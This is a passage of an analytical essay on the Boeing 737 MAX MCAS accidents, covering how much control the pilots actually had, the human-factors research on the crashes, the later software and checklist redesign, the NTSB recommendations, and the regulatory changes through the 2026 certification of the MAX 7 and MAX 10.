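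The captain of the same flight blamed the Speed Trim System but still used the right switches, which shows that a pilot did not need to identify the source exactly. He only had to realize that the stabilizer was moving by itself and would do so again. A description of MCAS would have told him both, but a good description of the symptoms might have done so too, even without naming the system.

Pilots also had the means to stop MCAS, but until they used them they had to hold the nose up by pulling on the column, and not everyone can pull hard enough to do so for long. In *Human Factors & Aviation Safety* (2019), the human factors engineer Mica Endsley cited an FAA study to Congress on behalf of her profession's US society. In that study, more than 60 percent of women and 15 to 65 percent of men, depending on age, could not exert the short-term force that the rules allow designers to require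 of pilots. The pull on Ethiopian 302 was well above that force.

Time was also a problem, especially on Ethiopian 302, where the crew had about half a minute. Woods and Sarter's "escalation principle" helps explain why that time was so hard to use. As trouble grows, people have more to watch, work out and tell each other, which leaves them less attention for a confusing machine just when they need more to understand it.

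Endsley also cited a NASA study in which crews responded correctly to 86 percent of "textbook" emergencies but only 7 percent of those they had not trained for. A false MCAS activation fell between the two, because pilots had learned the procedure but not this pattern of symptoms. The difference between the figures suggests how much Boeing was assuming when it expected crews to recognize the failure, though neither figure can serve as a failure rate for MCAS.

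### The objection that pilots could always override it

The strongest objection to the double bind theory is that pilots could have overridden MCAS with electric trim or switched it off, as the FAA pointed out. Air Facts Journal's *Boeing 737 MAX* defends the approach as the "age-old concept" of treating pilots as a critical element of the system. Designers have always relied on pilots to handle engine failures and faulty instruments, and nobody says those pilots lack authority. The recordings also support the objection, since they show that the Lion Air captain overrode MCAS 21 times in a row without knowing it existed.

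An override can give its holder effective authority even if the holder does not know what is being overridden. A driver who brakes when a car speeds up unexpectedly has effective control of it, whatever caused the fault. The Denpasar captain also had effective control, although he misidentified the system he was stopping. It is therefore wrong to reply, as a general rule, that a formal override gives no effective authority without that knowledge.

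An override is only as useful as the pilot's ability to use it, and the more effective overrides on the MAX required more knowledge. The column cutout required no diagnosis, but it was disabled while MCAS was active. With electric trim, pilots had to keep pressing the switch until the control force was gone. The cutout switches were the lasting remedy, but pilots had to recognize a runaway and fully trim the airplane before using them. Engine failures are different because pilots practice them in the form they are likely to encounter.

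The handover on Lion Air 610 is the strongest case for this narrower reply. The first officer had the same switches and formal authority as the captain, but he did not have the captain's habit of trimming fully, so he lacked the captain's effective control.

The reply applies less well to Ethiopian 302, whose crew had received Boeing's bulletin and probably knew roughly what they were overriding. To stop MCAS from moving the stabilizer, they had to give up the only practical means of moving it themselves. A separate switch for MCAS would have let them disable it without losing that control.

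Sullenberger testified to Congress that Boeing had added a computer-controlled feature to a human-controlled airplane without the reliability and redundancy that a computer-controlled system requires. His point is a good answer to the appeal to tradition. Designers can rely on pilots to handle a simple machine that seldom surprises them, or they can build a complicated one that hardly ever fails. MCAS fit neither approach, because it was complicated enough to confuse pilots and depended on a single angle-of-attack vane.

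### Where researchers on the MAX differ

Endsley's testimony to Congress is the fullest application of the theory to the two crashes. She said that blaming pilots does nothing to fix the underlying problems, and that training cannot make up for poor design in the long run. In one study she cited, researchers recreated an earlier automation accident, and 10 of 12 pilots made the same error as the original crew.

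She listed seven design principles that could have prevented the MAX accidents. Automation should be reliable, leave the user in command, show what it is doing, and come with training that lets people experience its failures. It should not add distracting work, each alarm should have only one meaning, and it should help people make sense of several alarms at once. For MCAS, she thought this meant comparing both vanes, showing the crew each time the system acted, and letting them stop it with the column, as they could with other electric trim. An earlier version for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, she noted, had compared two sensors and acted only once, so Boeing already knew how to build a version that left pilots with much more control.

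Parts of her account need correcting. She said the pilots had not known about MCAS before the accidents. That was true of Lion Air 610 but is doubtful for Ethiopian 302, because the airline had distributed the bulletin and the FAA's directive. She also said the aircraft had no display showing that MCAS was acting on the trim, but the trim wheels did show the movement, though not its source.

Her explanation of the Ethiopian crew's high speed is more debatable. She thought the crew had probably lost situation awareness, an accurate grasp of what was happening around them, because they relied too much on the autothrottle. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, has long criticized such explanations, arguing that "lost" awareness is mostly the difference between what a crew knew at the time and what an investigator knows later. In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, a talk he gave between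 the two crashes, Dekker (2019) described two fundamentally different ways to understand automation surprise. The first is to measure an individual's thinking against a norm, and the second is to study how people make sense of a situation together, with thinking spread across the crew and their instruments.

The difference affects what an investigator looks for on Ethiopian 302. An investigator who starts from lost awareness will ask why the pilots failed to notice their speed. But late in the flight both pilots called out the speed, so the investigator has to explain why they did not then reduce thrust. Dekker's second approach leads more directly to the EAIB's answer, that other cockpit cues indicated the aircraft was too slow. Endsley had only the preliminary report, and her approach has the practical advantage of leading directly to displays that engineers can build and test.

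Other researchers have focused more on the design than on what the pilots were thinking. Barshi, Degani and colleagues (2024), in *Models of Human-Automation Systems*, used formal analysis, which checks a model of a design against general properties it ought to have, and found two main vulnerabilities and one usability concern in the MAX. Such a method could in principle find a problem before anyone flies the aircraft, and it does not depend on judging a crew. Van Paassen, Reitsma and colleagues (2021) discussed the "heated discussion" over why the crews seemed to perform the runaway trim checklist so poorly. They cautioned that even people who know about hindsight bias have to work to understand what such actions meant to the crew at the time.

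### Moral crumple zones

People who have responsibility without much control are also likely to get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. This may happen by accident or by design, and news coverage can encourage it because reporters need an explanation long before investigators have finished.

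Elish's main example was Three Mile Island. A clogged filter led to a shutdown, a relief valve jammed open, and workers had left other valves closed after a test. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level that mattered, and operators who thought there was too much water shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without the human failures. Elish did not deny that the operators had made the accident worse, but she objected that attention shifted to them from the people who had designed the control room and put off repairs.

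She also discussed Air France 447, noting that William Langewiesche had called that crash especially tragic because the fatal error was so easy to fix. He later made a similar case against the MAX crews.

The MAX fits her pattern only in part. Some commentators did blame the pilots at once, and the two switches made this easy, because an unused override looks like negligence to anyone who already knows the solution. But regulators grounded the aircraft, prosecutors charged Boeing, and Ethiopia's investigators left the crew out of the probable cause. The only individual whom prosecutors charged, Mark Forkner, worked for Boeing and had not been flying the aircraft.

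Elish's idea is better used to raise a suspicion of misplaced blame than to reach a verdict. Blame is misplaced only if it exceeds the control a person had, so someone has to work out how much control that was. The Lion Air first officer had very little in his last minute. The Ethiopian crew had more control over their thrust, and criticizing them for leaving it at takeoff power does not make them a moral crumple zone, as long as the criticism of Boeing is in proportion.

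### Comparisons with human oversight of AI

The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's paper to office work in which a person monitors AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, and intervenes if something goes wrong. MCAS partly fits this argument, because Boeing relied on pilots as a safeguard without checking whether they could do the job, but the details differ. MCAS followed a short set of fixed rules that Boeing could have explained to pilots in a page, whereas nobody can describe an AI agent's behavior so completely. Unlike pilots who were not told about MCAS, a person supervising an agent knows that it exists and has usually given it the task. That person also often has more time to think than a pilot flying near the ground.

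MCAS is a poor example of people trusting a machine too much. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people follow an automated cue without checking evidence within easy reach. In the strong form, they follow it although they know of evidence against it. Both forms require a cue that people choose to follow. The MAX pilots pulled against MCAS from its first movement, and before the Lion Air crash they had no opinion of its reliability because they had never heard of it. Telling someone who supervises an AI and approves its bad work out of misplaced trust to be more skeptical might help, but the same advice would have done nothing for the pilots of Lion Air 610.

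## How the aircraft and the rules were changed

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA still expected pilots to deal with a false MCAS activation. It had studied the data from the Denpasar flight and, according to the FAA's 2020 review, concluded that "an average crew with no prior awareness" could work out the failure and use existing procedures. One crew's experience was weak evidence for this, particularly because a third pilot was in the cockpit. The agency told Boeing to work on the software while airlines kept flying the MAX.

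The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash, and lifted the order on 18 November 2020. For the redesign, it set a much stricter standard that the original MCAS could not have met. Under this standard, safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

### Changes that reduce reliance on pilots

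Both flight control computers now receive readings from both angle-of-attack vanes. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software turns off MCAS and the rest of the Speed Trim System until the end of the flight. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for sensor tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. The difference was far larger on both accident flights, so the new software would have turned off MCAS.

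When the vanes roughly agree, the software uses the middle value of the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. For example, if the previous result was 4 degrees and the vanes read 3 and 7, the result stays at 4. This limits the effect of a vane that swings back and forth.

MCAS can still run on a single vane if the aircraft detects an electrical fault in the other one and discards its reading. A false activation would then require a second, independent failure on the same flight, which the FAA considers extremely improbable.

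Boeing also stopped MCAS from repeating its commands. MCAS now activates only if the measured angle of attack rises from below the threshold to above it after the flaps are up and while the pilots are flying manually. On all three flights the left vane was already reading too high before the flaps came up, so this requirement alone would probably have prevented the activations. Electric trim pauses MCAS but no longer resets it, and the total movement before and after a pause cannot exceed one command, which is at most 2.5 degrees.

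A third change limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer in total. The software compares the stabilizer's current position with its position when MCAS first acted, and turns MCAS off if the difference reaches a limit. Pilots should then be able to hold the aircraft level with the column, without using the trim or cutout switches. Boeing had assumed they could do this with the original design. The limit probably offers less protection if the aircraft is already out of trim when MCAS starts, as on Ethiopian 302, but the FAA does not expect the software ever to reach it.

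The best evidence that the FAA had changed its approach is that it required a fix for a failure that played no part in either crash. During the review, engineers found that a fault inside a flight control computer could move the stabilizer and that the crew would have to intervene in time. The fault was extremely unlikely, and pilots had a runaway stabilizer procedure for it, but the FAA still required a technical solution. Each computer now checks the other's trim commands and blocks the faulty ones if the two computers disagree for a total of one second. Airlines may no longer dispatch a MAX unless both computers are working.

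### Changes that inform and train pilots

The AOA DISAGREE alert now works on every MAX, whether or not the airline bought the optional angle-of-attack indicator. The alert still has a threshold of 10 degrees of difference between the two vanes. If they differed by between 5.5 and 10 degrees, the crew would get a general caution, a flight control light and a SPEED TRIM FAIL light, but no message that the vanes disagree. The SPEED TRIM FAIL alert requires no action from the crew.

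Boeing revised or added eight checklists in the flight manual. Several of the changes closely match problems that occurred on the three flights or in the simulator sessions that followed.

| Earlier problem | Change to the checklists |
|---|---|
| The stabilizer paused between movements, so it did not resemble a runaway. | The runaway procedure now also covers movement that is "not appropriate for flight conditions". |
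| The Ethiopian crew cut the power before trimming out the force. | Using electric trim to reduce the force on the column is a memorized step. |
| The same crew left takeoff thrust set. | Controlling airspeed with the thrust levers is a memorized step. |
| The trim wheel would not turn. | A note explains that slowing down makes manual trimming easier. |
| Crews struggled with the unreliable airspeed checklist. | Pilots can identify a reliable airspeed without looking up reference tables. |
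| A controller's altitude readout could repeat the aircraft's own error. | Pilots select a transponder that sends a reliable altitude. |

These changes address many of the criticisms of the 2018 bulletin and directive, but they help only if a crew remembers the steps or finds the right page.

The FAA also required simulator training, which Boeing had worked hard to avoid. Before flying the MAX, US airline pilots must practice handling an MCAS activation near a stall, a runaway stabilizer that they correct by turning the trim wheel by hand, and a false high angle-of-attack reading on takeoff. Their ground training covers what MCAS does, how to use the trim wheel, and how speed affects the force needed to turn it.

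The simulator requirement was a limited reversal. Early in the redesign, FAA training officials had provisionally decided that ground training would be enough, because the MAX handled like its predecessor. An advisory board of experts who had not worked on the original certification later noted that Boeing had proposed the simulator session, partly because the aircraft had been out of service for over a year. The FAA classed the session as one-time "special training" and did not change the training level for moving from the older 737 to the MAX or add the session to pilots' recurrent training.

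### What the FAA still expected of crews

The redesign keeps a failed angle-of-attack vane from moving the stabilizer, but the failure can still set off the stick shaker and make the instruments disagree. The FAA again rated this failure "major", a classification that still depended on crews being able to cope with it.

Boeing and the FAA put four airline crews, three from the United States and one from abroad, through realistic simulator flights without telling them what to do. Each crew faced at least four of seven scenarios, which included a vane breaking off during takeoff, a 40-degree sensor error and a faulty trim command from a computer. These flights provided better evidence than Boeing's development tests, which had used the company's own pilots and left out the sensor failure.

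Testing four crews can expose a common problem, but four is too few to show that a problem is rare. If half of all crews would mishandle a scenario, all four would still handle it correctly about 6 percent of the time. The FAA also relied on the safety record of the previous 737 generation. That record is more relevant now than it was for the original MCAS, because a vane failure on the redesigned MAX is much more like one on the older aircraft.

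Some foreign authorities suggested letting pilots silence a false stick shaker warning by pulling its circuit breaker. The FAA agreed that less noise would help, and six of its pilots tried the idea in 42 simulator runs. They could not reach the breaker with their seat belts and shoulder harnesses properly fastened, and one had to leave his seat. Pulling a nearby breaker by mistake could silence the stick shaker while creating other hazards that were hard to notice. The FAA therefore rejected the proposal. The tests gave it good reason not to have pilots pull the breaker, but they did not show that crews were better off with the noise.

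### Why nobody can measure each change separately

The FAA's 2020 directive required the software, the alert and the checklists together, and the training requirement took effect at the same time. No group of aircraft therefore had only the new software or only the trained pilots. By then, almost every MAX pilot had also learned about MCAS from the news.

The failure is too rare for flight records to show whether the changes work. Boeing's earlier data showed about one stick-shaker warning around takeoff per 9.6 million flight hours. At that rate, 20 million hours of MAX flying would produce about two cases. The software would also have disabled MCAS in both, so neither would show whether the new runaway procedure or training worked against it.

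Engineers can predict how the software will respond to a given sensor reading and test it repeatedly. The value of the checklists and training is much harder to predict because it depends on how people behave under stress. It is therefore reasonable to credit the software with most of the improvement, but nobody can quantify how much the checklists and training contributed.

### Whether the original design broke the rules

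Some critics think the rules were adequate and that the FAA failed to enforce them. *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, an unsigned paper on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee, takes the design problems the FAA listed in 2020 and matches them to regulations that it argues the aircraft violated:

- **14 CFR 25.671:** an aircraft must be able to continue safely after any single failure in its flight controls, without exceptional skill or strength from the pilot. Probable malfunctions may have only minor effects on the controls.
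- **14 CFR 25.672:** pilots must get a clear warning of any failure in a stability system that would be unsafe if they did not know about it.
- **14 CFR 25.1309:** a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be extremely improbable.

The FAA approved the redesigned MCAS under the certification rules that already applied to the MAX, so it did not need a new law to require two sensors. The review also found that some of the stabilizer's wiring did not meet a 2007 separation standard, a violation that neither Boeing nor the FAA had caught in the original certification. Boeing had to reroute the wiring in 12 areas of the aircraft.

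The argument about MCAS itself is less conclusive. Whether pilots could survive a single failure without exceptional skill depended on how they would respond, and Boeing had assumed they would respond well. Critics say the response times it assumed were "unreasonably short". They may be right, but Boeing based those times on guidance the FAA had published. The critics' point about warnings depends less on reaction times, because Boeing provided no alert for a false activation. But Boeing could have argued that a turning trim wheel and a heavy control column were warning enough.

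The FAA could therefore have demanded a safer design under the existing rules, and should have. But even if it had enforced every rule strictly, it would have needed a way to check assumptions about pilots, and the guidance did not provide one.

### The NTSB's recommendations

The NTSB (2019) made seven recommendations to the FAA, all intended to make those assumptions more realistic. The FAA gave its first detailed response in the 2020 review.

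| Number | What the NTSB asked the FAA to do | FAA's response in November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Make Boeing consider how all the alerts together affect pilots' responses on the MAX, and change the design, procedures or training where needed. | It had reviewed the new safety analysis and was assessing crew workload. |
| A-19-11 | Require the same for all other US-certified airliners. | It was developing a plan. |
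| A-19-12 | Tell foreign regulators about A-19-11 and encourage them to consider it. | It was developing a plan. |
| A-19-13 | Develop methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognize and respond to failures. | It would consider this in planning research. |
| A-19-14 | Write those methods into its rules and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions it already allowed. | The same. |
| A-19-15 | Develop standards for systems that help pilots diagnose failures. | The same. |
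| A-19-16 | Require such systems on airliners. | The same. |

By the time the MAX returned to service, the FAA had acted mainly on the recommendation about the MAX. The four recommendations that would have changed how manufacturers assess every new airliner were still at the planning stage.

When it certified the MAX 7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts that addressed NTSB recommendations. This statement is most relevant to A-19-10, but it does not close that recommendation, because the NTSB decides whether the FAA has done enough.

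### New law and guidance on pilot response

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose to the FAA any system that operates a safety-critical flight control without a command from the crew, including how that system can fail. If this rule had applied to the original MAX, it would have been much harder for Boeing to leave part of the agency with an outdated description of MCAS.

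The Act also ordered an expert review of the assumptions that the FAA and manufacturers make about pilots. The reviewers had to examine how long pilots need to respond, particularly when a failure sets off several conflicting alerts. They also had to consider how pilots' skills and training vary around the world, a central issue in the argument over airmanship.

Regulators have since revised much of the guidance on safety assessment. The FAA proposed a rule on system safety assessments in December 2022 and adopted it in 2024. GAMA, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, lists accompanying draft guidance on flight-control failures and "control authority awareness", meaning that pilots should know when a control is near its limit. Such a warning could have helped a crew whose elevators could not counter the stabilizer, but Boeing still would not have known how quickly that crew would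 respond.

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, dealt more directly with the assumptions about how crews respond. In guidance reported by FlightGlobal, it acknowledged that a "disparity may exist" between how manufacturers assume crews will respond and what crews do. It also pointed out that whether a crew's action works as expected directly affects how a failure is classified. The original "major" rating for MCAS was weak because it relied on crews responding as assumed.

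The FAA continued its human factors work in 2026, though not all of it concerns pilot response. AIN's *FAA Seeks Input on Updated Flightdeck Controls Draft Advisory Circular* (2026) describes a draft update to guidance on touchscreens, speech recognition, switches and knobs. Better controls reduce errors, but the draft would not settle how much time designers may assume a pilot needs to recognize a failure. The comment period closed on 24 September, and four days later the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no other certification drafts.

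### The missing data

Better methods of judging risk also require data on what pilots do. In 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general examined how the FAA judges risk after an accident. The review found that the FAA had no measurable data on human factors, such as how pilots react when something goes wrong, and that its engineers did not all receive the same training or guidance, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. The FAA accepted all seven of the resulting recommendations and set dates for completing them.

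The finding casts doubt on the FAA's estimate, made after the Lion Air crash, that 99 out of 100 crews would respond in time. The agency had little data on which to base that figure. The estimate helped determine whether the MAX could keep flying, and an error of a few percentage points would have multiplied the expected number of crashes.

For GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), human factors specialists at aircraft and avionics companies reviewed 12 documents on the MAX and made 15 recommendations. They found no guidance on how to validate assumptions about crews in a functional hazard assessment, which suggests that the FAA had not yet delivered the methods the NTSB had asked for in recommendation A-19-13.

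The group's first recommendation was that industry create such a method itself. Manufacturers would document each assumption about the crew and test it with representative pilots, alone and together with the other alerts and procedures that the failure would trigger. The tests would also cover parts of the aircraft that had not changed. For MCAS, Boeing would have had to simulate a failed vane with ordinary airline crews, which it did not do.

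GAMA represents companies that would have to follow any new rules, so it has an interest in flexible methods that manufacturers control. Its specialists concluded that existing guidance already dealt adequately with many of the recommendations made after the crashes, and they moved some work from regulators to industry. Their proposals may still be sound, and their admission about the missing guidance is more credible because it does not make their industry look good. But a method that companies write and apply to themselves could repeat the problem with the original certification, when the FAA saw Boeing's conclusions but not the assumptions behind them.

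The group's later work has produced methods rather than measurements. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) describes a procedure in which specialists identify a possible crew error, judge its severity, add safeguards and judge the severity again. The procedure is qualitative and voluntary. An engineer who used it on MCAS might well have identified a short press of the trim switch as a dangerous error, but would still not have known how many pilots would make it. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation* addresses the lack of detailed criteria for choosing test pilots who resemble the people who will fly the aircraft.

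### The dispute over crew alerts

The 737 alerts its pilots through a collection of lights, messages, sounds and the stick shaker. The 2020 Act required newly certified airliners to have a more integrated system, which separates urgent warnings from less serious alerts and helps the crew decide what to do first. The requirement took effect two years later, in December 2022, before Boeing had finished certifying the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10.

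Congress then changed the law so that the requirement covered only aircraft whose manufacturers had applied for certification on or after 27 December 2020, which exempted both models. CAPA, an aviation news and analysis service, reported while the deal was pending that existing MAX aircraft would need two further safeguards in return.

Supporters of the exemption could argue that pilots move between versions of the 737, and that a different alerting system on two of them might confuse them. The FAA had also defended the existing system in 2020, citing more than 170 million flight hours on the previous generation. Critics saw the exemption as a favor to Boeing. The Spanish blogger Wicho (2022), in *Boeing se libra de tener que hacer costosas modificaciones en la cabina*, attributed the change to months of intense lobbying that spared the company expensive cockpit modifications.

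The consistency argument is reasonable for pilots who fly several versions of the 737, but it can justify keeping an old design in every future version. It was also why Boeing had wanted the MAX to need so little new training. The NTSB had asked for systems that help pilots prioritize among several alerts, and the exemption left the 737 without one.

The two safeguards address specific problems from the crashes. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) describes them as a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed warnings. "Synthetic" means that a computer estimates the angle from other measurements. Comparing two vanes can show that one is wrong but not which one, and a third source can help identify it. The shutoff would let a crew silence a false stick shaker without having to find a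 circuit breaker. It could also have helped with the contradictory warnings on Ethiopian 302.

A shutoff also creates a risk, because a crew could silence a genuine stall warning. Unlike the software changes of 2020, this safeguard depends on pilots correctly judging whether the warning is false before they use the shutoff.

### Certification and retrofits

The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026 and the MAX 10 on 20 October. In *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, Ryan (2026) describes the MAX 10 as the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 Act, including those for safety assessments and human factors. Boeing is due to deliver the first MAX 10 to the Canadian airline WestJet in 2027, according to Werner (2026) in *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*.

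Earlier in October, the FAA had decided that a fault in the MAX 10's navigation software did not prevent certification. The fault affects automated navigation during some missed approaches, when a crew abandons a landing and climbs away. According to *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (Ryan, 2026), the agency reasoned that pilots remain in control when the fault occurs. This may be correct, since a crew that can see a wrong course can fly the right one. But regulators had also regarded pilots as in control of MCAS, so the FAA's reasoning depends on evidence that crews will notice the error in time.

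The MAX 10's approval triggered deadlines for the rest of the fleet. From 20 October 2027, the FAA may not issue an airworthiness certificate for a newly built MAX of any version unless its design includes both safeguards. From 20 October 2029, no US-registered MAX may fly without them. Boeing, as the holder of the type certificate, must pay for the changes, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026). Until an airline modifies its older aircraft, their crews have the redesigned MCAS and the new checklists, but no approved way to silence a false stick shaker.
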